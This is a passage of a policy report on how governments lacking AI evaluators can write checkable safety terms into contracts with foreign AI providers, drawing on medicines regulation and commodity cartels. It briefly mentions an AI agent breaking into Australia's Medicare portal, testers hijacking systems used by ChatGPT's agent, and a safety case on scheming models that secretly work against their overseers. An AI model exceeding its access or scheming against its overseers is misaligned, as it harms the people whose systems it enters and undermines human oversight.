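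| Brazil, July 2025 | Court orders to social media companies, and the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro | Announced a 50% tariff and opened a trade investigation | Brazil passed a law on children's online safety in September |
| Malaysia, October 2025 | Plans to make platforms and cloud companies pay into a local fund | Included the issue in a tariff deal | Malaysia agreed not to impose the payment on American companies |
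| European Union, December 2025 | Rules and fines for technology companies | Threatened fees and restrictions on European firms | The EU opened its investigation into Grok the next month |

Canada is the clearest example of a threat that worked, because the government reversed a tax just before the first payments were due. Brazil's case is harder to interpret. Trump's letter to its president complained about both social media and the prosecution of a political ally, so nobody can say how large a tariff the digital rules alone would have brought.

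None of the four disputes was about testing AI models. Washington may object less to safety tests than to taxes, because a tax takes money from a company every year, while a test might cost it little and improve its product. But in August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on American chip exports against any country whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. A country that lost its supply of chips would have trouble running AI at all.

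A threat can weaken a host state's bargaining position even if the home state never carries it out. In the earlier example of a benefits service, the ministry's fallback before adoption was 40, the provider's was 20, and the state's share was 60. Suppose that rejecting the provider would now bring tariffs that cost the country 30. The state's fallback drops to 10 and its share to 45. If the ministry accepts weaker safety terms without objecting, there will be no public record of a dispute, so the known cases probably understate the effect.

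The Asian blocks on Grok suggest that the pressure has limits. Malaysia blocked the chatbot less than three months after signing its deal with Washington. Indonesia blocked it while still completing its own trade agreement, which the two presidents signed in February 2026, less than three weeks after Indonesia restored access. Both governments were responding to sexualised images of real people, a reason that American officials would have found awkward to oppose. Those officials might object more readily to a demand for routine tests of a popular product.

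American courts can also limit the threats. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the president could not impose tariffs under the emergency law he had been using. The ruling removed his fastest way to impose tariffs and put deals like Malaysia's in doubt. The administration still had slower options, and its trade representative named discrimination against American technology companies as a subject for new investigations.

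### How a home state can protect foreign users

American regulation and testing can benefit people in countries that had no part in either. OpenAI reports that voluntary work with the American and British testing bodies has improved its safeguards against biological misuse and led it to fix security faults in widely used products. In 2025, American testers found a way to take control of computer systems that ChatGPT's agent was using and to impersonate its user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Users in Chile got the same fix as users in the United States, although Chile had done nothing to obtain it.

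OpenAI chose these examples, and the work was voluntary. Still, the fixes are a concrete benefit that few host states could have secured alone.

Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical incidents to the state. A Rwandan official can read the frameworks for free and ask whether Anthropic follows the same procedures for Rwanda's services. The incident reports are less useful to her, because they go to California's emergency office, which will publish only anonymised summaries. A host state could ask the provider to send it the same report on the same day. This would add little work, because the provider would already have written the report.

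Home-state law can also work against the host. American authorities can use a legal order to require an American company to hand over data it holds in another country. Moving a ministry's records to a local data centre does not prevent this if an American company still controls them.

### Rivalry between home states

Competition between the United States and China can lead to better offers for a host state. In July 2025, three days after Trump's order on AI exports, China proposed a global AI cooperation organisation and promised to help developing countries. Cheap Chinese open-weight models also give a ministry more bargaining power with American providers.

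The United Arab Emirates has used the rivalry between the United States and China to its advantage. Its AI company G42 once relied on Chinese equipment, which worried American officials. G42 agreed to remove the equipment, and in 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. The two companies also gave the American and Emirati governments binding assurances about security and responsible development. The Emirates had money, energy and a strategic position to bargain with, so a poorer state could not expect the same terms. But the case shows that a provider can accept binding commitments when its home government strongly wants the deal.

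In the benefits example, if a subsidised Chinese offer raised the ministry's fallback from 40 to 60, the ministry's share would rise from 60 to 70. The ministry could take the gain as a lower price, or ask both bidders to test their models in the national language and publish the results. Otherwise, the bidders would probably compete on price, free training and speed, because a minister can announce those at a signing ceremony.

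## Which safety commitments can a government check without its own evaluators?

A government without evaluators should write its agreements so that ordinary staff would notice a breach, for example because a document is missing or a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a malaria drug.

### How hard different commitments are to check

The table starts with the commitments that are easiest to check.

| Commitment | What a government needs to check it | What the check can miss |
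|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety report | An internet connection | Whether the report is accurate |
| Name a responsible contact | An email or a phone call | Whether the contact has any authority |
| Give notice of model changes | A fixed set of questions that staff ask every week | Changes that do not affect those answers |
| Report incidents | Complaints from users and news from other countries | Incidents that only the provider knows about |
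| Undergo an independent audit | Someone to choose the auditor and read the report | Anything the auditor was not asked to examine |
| Meet a standard in local languages | Fluent speakers who know the subject | Rare failures |
| Keep dangerous capabilities below a limit | Evaluators with special access to the model | Abilities that the testers failed to bring out |
| Have no hidden behaviour | Access to the model's internals, and methods that researchers are still developing | Possibly the behaviour itself |

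Officials can easily check whether an incident notice arrived on time, but they can't tell how many notices the provider should have sent. They can also look for model changes by asking a chatbot a set of questions every week. If it usually gets 95 of 100 right and one week gets only 80, something has probably changed, and the ministry can ask the provider what it was.

A government can sometimes replace a commitment it cannot check with one it can. For example, a provider could promise to hand over a test report from the British testing body that names the exact version on sale, instead of promising that its model cannot help with a cyberattack. Liberia's tax authority did something similar when it used a published ore price instead of a mining company's invoices. But the government would then know only what the British testers found, and they may have missed something.

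### What providers promise in their safety frameworks

Many leading providers publish a safety framework, which explains how they will identify and control catastrophic risks. A ministry could attach this document to its contract for free, but would often gain little by doing so.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of these frameworks for the non-profit SaferAI. They used 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, including whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100 percent, giving less credit for phrases such as "may consider" than for firm promises. They then combined the scores across four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process.

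The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) graded nine companies' frameworks using indicators developed by SaferAI. Its panel of seven experts used evidence available up to 3 June and could weigh the indicators as they saw fit.

| Provider | SaferAI score, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | Not graded |
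| Meta | 21% | C− |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | D |
| NVIDIA | 16% | Not graded |
| Magic | 11% | Not graded |
| Naver | 10% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 8% | Not graded |
| Z.ai | Not scored | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not scored | D− |
| DeepSeek | Not scored | F |
| Mistral | Not scored | F |

The median SaferAI score was 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so companies could already have made much stronger promises. The grades and percentages use different scales, so the table does not show whether any framework improved. SaferAI also updated its ratings in July 2026.

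Both assessments have limits. Stelling and colleagues scored what companies wrote, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The Future of Life Institute used a wider range of evidence, but had to assume that the companies' official reports were truthful.

The four companies at the bottom of the table had not published a framework. Three of them are Chinese, so a ministry that keeps a Chinese open-weight model as its fallback may have no safety commitments from the developer.

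Companies can also openly break commitments they have published. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests, although the company's framework committed it to sharing results. Anyone could see that the card was missing, but no customer had a contract that penalized xAI for omitting it.

Companies can also change their promises. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a lasting replacement. A ministry can protect itself by attaching a dated copy of the framework to its contract and requiring its consent to any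 weaker version. It should also change "may" to "will" in the few passages it cares about most.

### Parity clauses

Under a parity clause, the provider must give the state whatever safety information it gives to larger regulators. Trade agreements have long included similar clauses, in which a country promises one partner any better terms it later offers another.

To write the clause, officials list the regulators it covers, such as the EU's AI Office and the authorities in California, and the documents they want for every model the state uses, including incident reports, test results and audits. The provider must send the state these documents on the same day that the regulator receives them. In return, the state promises to keep trade secrets confidential and names the few officials who may read them. Once a year, a senior manager at the provider signs a list of everything the provider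 sent to those regulators and explains anything it withheld from the state.

The yearly list makes the clause easier to check, because an official can compare it with the reports and summaries that foreign authorities publish and ask about any missing from the list. A manager also takes a bigger risk by signing a false list than by forgetting to send an email.

The clause's main weakness is that it gives the state only what larger regulators asked for. When an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal, nobody was injured, as far as anyone knows, so the break-in might not have counted as a "critical safety incident" under the new Illinois law, which mostly covers death, injury and catastrophic risk. A state therefore also needs its own, broader definition of an incident.

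Dias explains that the Electronic Communications Privacy Act bars American companies from giving personal communications to a foreign authority, even in anonymised form, unless the United States has a suitable agreement with that country. A ministry could avoid much of this problem by asking providers for test scores and descriptions of faults rather than other people's conversations.

### Evidence produced under foreign law

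The European Union and three American states require large developers to produce safety evidence, or soon will. A host state can use some of this evidence without passing its own law, much as medicines regulators use foreign regulators' assessments.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Evidence | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 | Frameworks, model reports and serious incident reports for the AI Office | Mostly EU officials; some summaries are public |
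| California | In force since January 2026 | Frameworks, model reports, and incident reports within 15 days | Frameworks and model reports are public; incident reports are confidential |
| New York | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to California, but incident reports within 72 hours | Frameworks and model reports will be public |
| Illinois | Takes effect in January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Similar to New York, plus a yearly independent audit | The audit report will be public, with redactions |

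The dates and deadlines for the American laws come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's guide for developers. All three states also require a report within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard in practice.

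These confidentiality rules mainly restrict what the authorities may release. They generally do not stop a company from giving a customer a copy of its own report, so a government can use a parity clause to obtain documents that it could not get by asking California's government.

Relying on these laws is risky because the Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). If Congress or a court overturned them, a contract clause that referred only to "reports required by law" would no longer oblige the provider to produce those reports. The contract should instead list the reports and require the provider to keep producing them even if the law changes.

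A host state can't enforce the laws itself. Only the Illinois attorney general can sue under the Illinois law, which caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These sums are trivial for the largest providers. However, McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* lists misleading statements among the violations that can lead to a fine. If a ministry found that a provider's public report contradicted its private statements to the ministry, the ministry could send both to the attorney general.

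Critics point out that borrowed evidence misses local risks, and the definitions in these laws support their point. California and Illinois define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Suppose a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous dose for one patient in each of 500 clinics over a year. No single incident would come close to any of these thresholds, so the provider might never have to report the problem. A health ministry has to arrange its own checks for such faults.

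### Safety documents that customers can use

Companies that buy parts for cars or trains usually get documents explaining the conditions under which each part is safe. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI developers provide similar documents.

They reached this conclusion through a role-playing exercise. A team of four spent twelve weeks deciding whether an imaginary robot manufacturer, RobotCorp, should let an AI agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 write code for robots that work beside people. Google DeepMind had published a safety case for that model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Google DeepMind's safety case addressed the risk of scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people in charge of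 it.

RobotCorp could not rely on this safety case. Google DeepMind had written it for use inside Google and assumed that Google's own staff and controls would oversee the model. Customers do not get that oversight. The case also covered only severe harm, which the reviewers took to mean more than $1 billion in damage, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million. Reviewers had also found serious gaps in the argument, and nobody had resolved them.

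Barrett and colleagues want developers to state the conditions under which a model is safe to use and what the customer must do to maintain them. They also want developers to describe how the model tends to fail and to publish test results for an identified version and setup. A health ministry could check much of this without evaluators. For example, if the developer requires a nurse to confirm every dose, the ministry can find out whether its clinics have enough nurses to do that.

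The exercise involved an imaginary company and a model from 2025, so it shows only that one published safety case was a poor fit for one plausible customer. According to Barrett and colleagues, frontier developers do not supply such documents. A ministry that asks for one may therefore have to accept only a few pages on its own service.

### Audits that the state chooses and the provider pays for

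An auditor can examine records that a ministry would never see. But if the provider selects and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to please the provider.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested a solution to this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories hired their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real figures were higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other inspectors to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

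A ministry can copy most of this arrangement. It decides which questions the audit must answer, and the provider pays a fixed fee into a separate account before the work begins. The ministry then chooses an auditor that has not recently done business with the provider. The auditor examines the records under a confidentiality agreement and sends its report to the ministry and the provider at the same time. The provider may correct errors and remove trade secrets, but it may not remove findings. The contract needs to state this explicitly, because none of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed had promised to let outside testers report their findings without interference.

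Measurements are harder to repeat in an AI audit than in a factory, where a second inspector can put another instrument in the chimney. Repeating a test of a model may require weeks of access. The ministry could still ask a second expert to recheck a few of the auditor's conclusions.

The Illinois law takes a weaker approach. The developer chooses the auditor, although neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must be given access to all the records it reasonably needs, but the developer can ban it from copying them or taking notes. The audit checks compliance with the Illinois law, so it does not cover the quality of medical advice in Nigeria. But a host state could save money from 2028 by asking the same auditor to answer a few extra questions.

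Latham & Watkins expect a shortage of auditors, because financial auditors rarely know much about AI safety and AI safety researchers rarely have audit experience. One place to look for them is Singapore, where a 2025 pilot described by Dias matched 17 organisations using AI with 16 specialist testing firms, some of them from elsewhere in Southeast Asia.

### Staged procurement, deposits and exit rights

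Under staged procurement, a government buys a service in steps and decides at each one whether to continue. A health ministry might start with five clinics for three months, expand to 50 for six months, and only then offer the service to all 500. The contract sets the conditions for each expansion in advance, such as a passed language test and no unreported incidents. If the provider fails to meet them, the ministry can decline to expand without having to prove a breach in court.

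This also preserves the ministry's bargaining power, because 450 clinics still work without the service and the provider has yet to win most of its revenue. The provider may charge more for the small early stages, because it must do much of the setup work before it knows whether the contract will grow.

RobotCorp's team made a similar plan. The team could not justify giving the whole company access to the AI agent, so it limited the proposal to product developers. It then postponed the deployment decision and recommended spending money on better controls and evidence first.

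The ministry needs a penalty it can collect for a breach after the last stage. Liability makes the provider pay for the damage it causes, but a small state may have to pursue a foreign company for years and then find that the company has no local assets. To avoid this, the provider can deposit money with a bank that both sides trust, under a contract that lists the breaches that allow the ministry to claim it. The bank can pay immediately for a missed deadline that anyone can confirm, while an independent expert decides disputed breaches, such as whether an answer was dangerous. If the ministry could take the money whenever it liked, the provider would face the same hold-up problem as a mining company and would probably refuse to pay a deposit.

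The ministry can easily check its right to export data and leave, because it can download the data every month. If the download is incomplete, a clerk will find out while the contract is still running.

### How large does a penalty have to be?

A provider that cares only about money will keep a commitment if breaking it costs at least as much, on average, as it saves:

chance of detection × penalty ≥ gain from the breach

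Suppose a provider promises to test its medical assistant in four local languages, at $500,000 each, then skips the tests and saves $2 million. If the ministry has a 10 percent chance of finding out, the penalty must be at least $20 million to deter this, because 10 percent of $20 million is $2 million. The ministry might pay that much for the service in a year, and few providers would accept that risk.

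Better reporting reduces the penalty the ministry needs. Suppose nurses have a 10 percent chance of exposing the breach, a yearly audit has a 20 percent chance, and an employee of the provider has a 15 percent chance. If these chances are independent, the breach has about a 61 percent chance of staying hidden (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.85) and a 39 percent chance of being detected, so a penalty of $5.2 million is enough.

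A ministry can cheaply improve these odds by adding a button to the assistant that lets nurses report bad answers, and by giving the provider's employees an address they can write to in confidence. The Illinois law will help employees come forward because it bans retaliation against safety staff who report violations to the authorities.

The ministry also has to collect the penalty. If it collects in only half of the cases it detects, the penalty must double to about $10.3 million. A deposit is therefore more useful than a larger fine that the ministry might not be able to collect. The Illinois fine of $1 million for a first violation would not deter a breach worth $2 million even if detection were certain, although bad publicity might.

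Penalties can also discourage reporting, because a provider that has to pay $5 million for every incident it reports has a strong reason not to report any. The ministry should charge little or nothing for an honest mistake that the provider reports promptly and fixes, and reserve the full penalty for concealment.

The deterrence condition applies only to deliberate breaches. A penalty cannot make a provider fix a fault it has never noticed, so the ministry still needs the language tests.

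### Terms for a health ministry

Suppose a health ministry wants an AI assistant that works in English and four local languages to help nurses in 500 clinics. The ministry could start from these terms.

| Draft term | Who would notice a breach? |
|---|---|
| The provider names a safety contact, who replies within two working days. | The official who writes to the contact |
| The provider gives 60 days' notice before it changes or withdraws the model. | Staff who ask the weekly questions; if the service stops, every nurse |
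| The provider reports any fault that could harm patients within 72 hours of discovering it, wherever it occurred. | Nurses, if they see the fault; otherwise an auditor, an employee or another customer |
| The provider sends the ministry the same safety documents as larger regulators, on the same day. | Officials who compare the yearly list with what regulators publish |
| Before each stage and each update, the assistant answers 300 new questions in each language without a dangerous answer. | The nurses who mark the answers |
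| An auditor chosen by the ministry and paid by the provider reports every year. | The ministry, if no report arrives; the auditor, if records are missing |
| The provider deposits $5.2 million before the national stage. | The bank |
| The ministry can export its records and corrections every month. | The clerk who downloads them |
| The model has no hidden dangerous behaviour. | Probably nobody |

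The ministry should replace the last term. It could require the provider to hand over every outside test of the model for dangerous capabilities, with the name of the version tested and a description of the access the testers had. An official can check whether those details are there, even if only an expert could judge the results.

Of the other terms, the incident term is the hardest to check, and it may be the most important. Its deadline starts when the provider discovers a fault, because waiting until the provider finished investigating could leave patients at risk for weeks. The ministry should reserve its largest penalty for breaches of this term.

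The language test takes time but no knowledge of machine learning. If a nurse needs three minutes to mark an answer, 300 answers take 15 hours. Two nurses for each of the four local languages would need 120 hours in total. The nurses should write new questions for each test, because the provider can see every question that passes through its servers and could prepare for the old ones.

A perfect result on 300 questions suggests only that the true rate of dangerous answers is below 1 percent. If nurses in each clinic ask ten questions a day, the assistant answers 5,000 a day across all clinics, and a rate just below 1 percent could mean almost 50 dangerous answers a day. Nurses should therefore still check each dose against the printed guidelines. The test is also hard for the provider to pass, since an assistant that averages one dangerous answer in 300 would fail about 63 percent of the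 time.

A small ministry may not get all of these terms. The provider has little reason to refuse the contact, the notice period, the monthly export and the parity clause, since they burden it the least. If the ministry can win only one of the more burdensome terms, it should choose the language test, because nobody else is likely to run it.

### When paperwork replaces safety

A provider could meet every deadline in such a contract and still sell a dangerous product. The risk is greatest when a state checks only how a company is organised. Dias suggests that countries unable to test models could use organisational practices and professional expertise as a baseline. ISO/IEC 42001, a widely used standard, covers how a company manages AI risks. A certificate shows that the company has procedures, but its chatbot may still confuse milligrams with micrograms.

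Barrett and colleagues warn that a safety case written with AI can seem coherent even if nobody involved understands it. They propose that the person who approves a system should have to explain the argument in their own words, without help from AI, and predict what would happen if part of it were wrong. That person should also list what they do not understand and state whether the decision depends on it. Some members of the RobotCorp team found gaps in their own knowledge while preparing for this, although they had helped build the case. The team designed the tests but did not try them, so nobody knows yet how well they work.

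In a simpler version for a health ministry, the official who approves each expansion could first spend a day in a clinic, watching nurses use the assistant and asking them which answers they no longer trust. If the provider's report lists no problems but the nurses describe several, the official has a good reason to delay the expansion.

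## What have shared regulators and joint bargaining achieved in other fields?

States that cannot oversee a powerful company alone can share experts, so that one good assessment serves all of them, or bargain together, so that the company risks losing several countries at once. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other. Ten health ministries could read the same excellent test report and still each sign a weak contract. A group of governments could also agree to block the same chatbot even if none of them had an evaluator.

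Medicines regulators have shared experts for decades. The best-known attempts at joint bargaining come from the 1970s, when exporters of copper, bauxite and oil tried to raise their prices.

### How WHO checks medicines for other countries

A tablet with too little active ingredient looks the same as a good one, so a health ministry without a laboratory struggles to tell them apart. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that 70 percent of countries have weak or inadequate systems for overseeing medicines and vaccines. WHO's prequalification programme does much of the checking for these countries. According to *Prequalification of health products* (WHO, 2026), the programme began in 1987 with vaccines for the UN children's agency, UNICEF, and expanded to medicines in 2001. By the end of 2025 it had listed more than 1,700 products.

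A manufacturer that wants a place on the list sends WHO a dossier of evidence on how it makes the product and whether it is safe and works. Reviewers study the dossier, and WHO may also test samples and inspect the factory. *Registering New Drugs for Low-Income Countries* reports that reviewers from richer and poorer countries worked in mixed teams, and that about a third of the reviewers came from Africa. If the product passes, WHO adds it to the public list, publishes a summary of the assessment and continues to monitor the product.

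Companies apply to the programme because UN agencies and other large buyers use its list to decide what to buy, and these purchases are worth billions of dollars a year. WHO is not a regulator and cannot force companies to apply.

A product prequalified by WHO still needs approval in each country. WHO's *Collaborative Registration Procedure for prequalified medicines and vaccines* describes a faster way to get it. The company sends the national regulator the same dossier that WHO approved. WHO then gives named officials confidential access to its full reports, and the regulator promises to decide within 90 days. This is an example of reliance, in which a regulator uses another authority's assessment but keeps the right to decide. Rethink Priorities' *An overview of WHO prequalification process usage and potential improvements* puts the median time under this procedure at 90 days, compared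 with about two years by the ordinary route. However, countries made only limited use of the procedure.

WHO's list of prequalified medicines has been a good guide to quality. *Combating poor-quality anti-malarial medicines* cites a 2008 survey in which 3 of 83 prequalified medicines failed quality tests, compared with 29 of 48 that were not prequalified. WHO's checks may not explain the whole difference, because careful manufacturers are more likely to apply. But the list is still useful to a buyer without a laboratory, who mainly needs to know which medicines are good.

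Funding is the programme's weak point. Rethink Priorities estimated that about half of it came from Unitaid, a global health agency, a fifth from the Gates Foundation and the rest from manufacturers' fees. After deep cuts in foreign aid, the department that runs the programme lost 35 experienced staff, according to WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026). The department still prequalified 29 finished medicines in 2025.

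### ZaZiBoNa

In 2013 the medicines regulators of Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia all had long backlogs and too few assessors, and some of the same applications were waiting in all four countries. They began assessing those applications together through a scheme called ZaZiBoNa. All 16 members of the Southern African Development Community now take part, but only nine have the capacity to assess medicines.

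*Evaluating the Success of ZaZiBoNa* (Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues, 2020) describes how an assessment works. A company sends the same dossier, with a fee, to at least two countries. A coordinator from Zimbabwe's regulator picks one country to review it and another to do a second review, and WHO checks the quality of their reports. Assessors from the participating countries discuss the product at a quarterly meeting and recommend whether to approve it, usually after two rounds of review. Each country then makes its own decision, so it keeps its sovereignty as well as its fees.

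By October 2019 the group had considered 289 products and finished reviewing 203. It recommended 56 percent of these and rejected 20 percent, and the companies withdrew the rest. The median time to a recommendation was nine months in most years but reached 18 months in 2018. *Regulatory Authority Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa* (Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the group had assessed 333 applications by December 2021, with an overall median time of 12 months.

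ZaZiBoNa's twelve-month figure covers only the time to the recommendation, so it can't be compared directly with the more than 650 days that some member countries took to approve medicines in 2020. After the recommendation, the company still has to wait for each country's decision. In 2022, Sithole and colleagues were still urging the scheme to measure and publish how long that took. In their survey of the nine active regulators, only two thought that the scheme led to faster approvals.

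All nine said it had improved their assessors' skills. Some of the researchers worked for Zimbabwe's regulator, so their praise for the scheme warrants more caution than the complaints they recorded.

East and West Africa have similar schemes with similar problems. Sithole, Ngum and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Three Regional Medicines Regulatory Harmonisation Initiatives in Africa*, found that national regulators in all three regions were supposed to decide within 90 days of a recommendation or, in West Africa, of the company's application. No region had a binding legal framework to enforce these deadlines. In southern and East Africa, companies also sent different dossiers to different countries, and a joint assessment is of little use to a country that has received an application for a slightly different product.

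Some states rely on a neighbour instead. Namibia, Eswatini and Mauritius recognise South Africa's decisions, and Zanzibar recognises Tanzania's.

### The Caribbean Regulatory System

The Caribbean Regulatory System, which serves 15 states with about 17 million people, began in 2016 with one full-time technical officer. An office that small could not assess medicines from scratch, so it accepts only products that WHO or a designated larger regulator, such as those of the United States, the European Union or Brazil, has already approved.

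*An evaluation of the Caribbean regulatory system centralized assessment process* (Liberti, Extavour and colleagues, 2020) describes how staff confirm that the company is offering exactly the product the larger authority approved, then review the most important parts of the dossier. They also look at evidence that the medicine will keep in a hot and humid climate, which a regulator in a cooler country might not need. If they recommend the product, each state has 60 days to accept or reject it.

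The median time to a recommendation rose from 57.5 days for ten products in 2017 to 148 days for eleven products in 2018. The technical officer's post had been vacant for about three months, and more of the applications required extra checks. One vacancy at a shared regulator can therefore delay medicines for a whole region.

The larger regulators did not share confidential information about the products, so the office had to use public sources and whatever the companies chose to provide. Liberti and colleagues explain that busy authorities give low priority to confidentiality agreements with very small regulators, which have little to offer in return. AI testing bodies in rich countries might treat small states the same way.

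By June 2025 the system had recommended 353 products, according to The Voice's *CARPHA strengthens medicine and vaccine oversight across the Caribbean* (2025). Guyana had registered 164 of them, Haiti five and the Bahamas two. Registrations understate how much countries use the system, because a country can also import a product based on a recommendation. The chief pharmacist of the Bahamas said the system had been extremely important in choosing COVID-19 vaccines. Even so, the effects of the recommendations varied widely between countries.

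Missing or weak laws account for part of the gap. Liberti and colleagues cite an analysis in which only 55 percent of the states legally required medicines to be approved before sale. In DIA Global Forum's *Healthy People, Healthy Spaces, Healthy Caribbean* (2023), the system's manager, Rian Extavour, said that some members still needed to write or strengthen their laws on assessing medicines.

The office also passes on news about products after they are approved, which may be as valuable as the assessments. When WHO accepted a longer shelf life for a COVID-19 vaccine, the office told its members, so they did not throw away usable doses. After a company reported a fake version of its COVID-19 medicine in one country, the office put the company in touch with the regulator there, which began to clamp down on unauthorised imports.

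### The African Medicines Agency

The African Union adopted the treaty for a continental medicines agency in February 2019, the same month OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early forerunner of ChatGPT. The agency began operating more than six years later, in October 2025. It inaugurated its technical committees on 26 October 2026 (allAfrica, *L'Agence africaine du médicament franchit une nouvelle étape*, 2026). Of the African Union's 55 members, 34 have ratified the treaty (allAfrica, *African Countries Must Act On the Call to Ratify the Ama Treaty*, 2026).

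ZaZiBoNa, by contrast, held its first assessment session in the year it was founded, because the heads of four regulators could set it up without a treaty. Without one, however, ZaZiBoNa could not make any country act. A treaty does not necessarily solve this. The agency's head, Delese Mimi Darko, writes in The New Times' *Building Africa's Pharmaceutical Future Starts With Regulation* (2026) that ending the fragmentation of African medicines markets does not mean replacing national regulators or removing national sovereignty.

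### Copper, bauxite and oil

When exporters of a commodity all sell less of it, the price rises. Whether they gain depends on how much of the world's supply they control and how easily buyers and other sellers can adjust. A rough formula for the percentage change in price is:

price rise = (group's share × group's cut) ÷ (buyers' response + outsiders' share × outsiders' response)

Each response is the percentage by which buyers use less, or outsiders produce more, when the price rises 1 percent. The figures below are illustrative, but the market shares are close to those of the copper and oil exporters in the early 1970s.

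| | Copper | Oil |
|---|---|---|
| Group's share of world supply | One-third | 55% |
| Buyers' response | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Outsiders' response | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Price rise if the group cuts sales by 10% | 7% | 38% |
| Change in the group's revenue | −4% | +24% |

Chile, Peru, Zambia and what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo founded the copper exporters' council, CIPEC, in 1967. After the copper price fell by more than half in 1974, the members agreed to cut exports by 10 percent and later by 15 percent. The price stayed low, and they abandoned the cuts in 1976. Manufacturers could replace copper with aluminium in power cables and plastic in pipes, or buy recycled copper, and mines in North America and elsewhere kept producing.

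Each member also had a reason to cheat. In the copper example, a country that secretly kept its sales unchanged would earn about 7 percent more while the others lost money. Chile's military government wanted to sell more copper, and later in the decade it opposed further cuts.

The International Bauxite Association began in 1974 in a much stronger position, because its members mined most of the non-communist world's bauxite (aluminium ore). Bauxite was also a small part of the cost of aluminium, so buyers would not use much less of it if its price rose. In a 1978 paper, the economist Robert Pindyck calculated that a well-run cartel could gain a lot in bauxite or oil but little in copper.

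Jamaica got much of that gain within months. Its 1974 levy, which was linked to the price of aluminium, increased its bauxite revenue about sevenfold. Several Caribbean neighbours copied the levy, but Australia, the association's largest producer, did not. The aluminium companies bought more from Australia and Guinea, and later from Brazil, which was not a member. Jamaica's output fell from about 15 million tonnes in 1974 to about 11 million in 1975, although a recession was also reducing demand. Jamaica lowered the levy in 1979.

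OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, achieved little in the decade after its founding in 1960. By 1973 its members produced more than half of the world's oil, other countries had little spare capacity, and drivers and power stations could not quickly replace oil. The price roughly quadrupled between October 1973 and January 1974, when Arab members also cut supplies for political reasons.

Given time, oil buyers found alternatives to OPEC. Power stations switched to coal and nuclear energy, and new fields opened in the North Sea and Alaska. In the early 1980s, Saudi Arabia propped up the price by cutting its own output by more than half, while other members exceeded their quotas. It ended these cuts in 1985, and the price collapsed the next year. OPEC's success therefore owed a lot to one very large member that was willing, for a time, to bear most of the cost.

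### Bargaining as buyers

Countries that use foreign AI are buyers, so they would bargain by withholding contracts and users, not a raw material such as ore. Small states in the eastern Caribbean have bought medicines jointly since 1986 and have generally paid much less than they would alone. One office invites bids and places the members' orders with the winner. The governments keep money at their shared central bank, so the supplier knows it will be paid promptly.

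Combining contracts does not automatically improve the terms. In the earlier example of a benefits service, the provider's fallback was 20 and the ministry's share was 60. If ten ministries refused the service together, the provider might have trouble replacing them all. If that reduced its fallback to 10 per contract, each ministry's share would rise to 65. But ten contracts worth $20 million each are only about 0.3 percent of a company's revenue if it takes in $65 billion a year. A provider of that size could probably replace them, leaving each ministry with 60.

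Countries that share a language can also gain by requesting the same test, which eases a provider's fear that one language test will lead to dozens more. If Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda all request the same Swahili test, the provider pays for it once and can use the result in three markets.

Members would still be tempted to undercut one another. A provider could offer one of the three governments free subscriptions in return for signing without the test. A country could also stay out of the dispute and still benefit if its neighbours won, because the safer Swahili model would probably be available there too. A group is more likely to stay together if its members make the same few demands and can all see whether the provider has met them. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok within a week of one another without a joint bargaining body like OPEC, because all three objected to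 the same visible harm.

### What AI shares with medicines

The medicines schemes point to five conditions for sharing experts successfully.

| Condition | Experience with medicines | Does frontier AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| A common file | Different dossiers for different countries undermined joint assessments | Partly. Large developers publish safety reports, but these rarely cover the filters and languages of a particular country |
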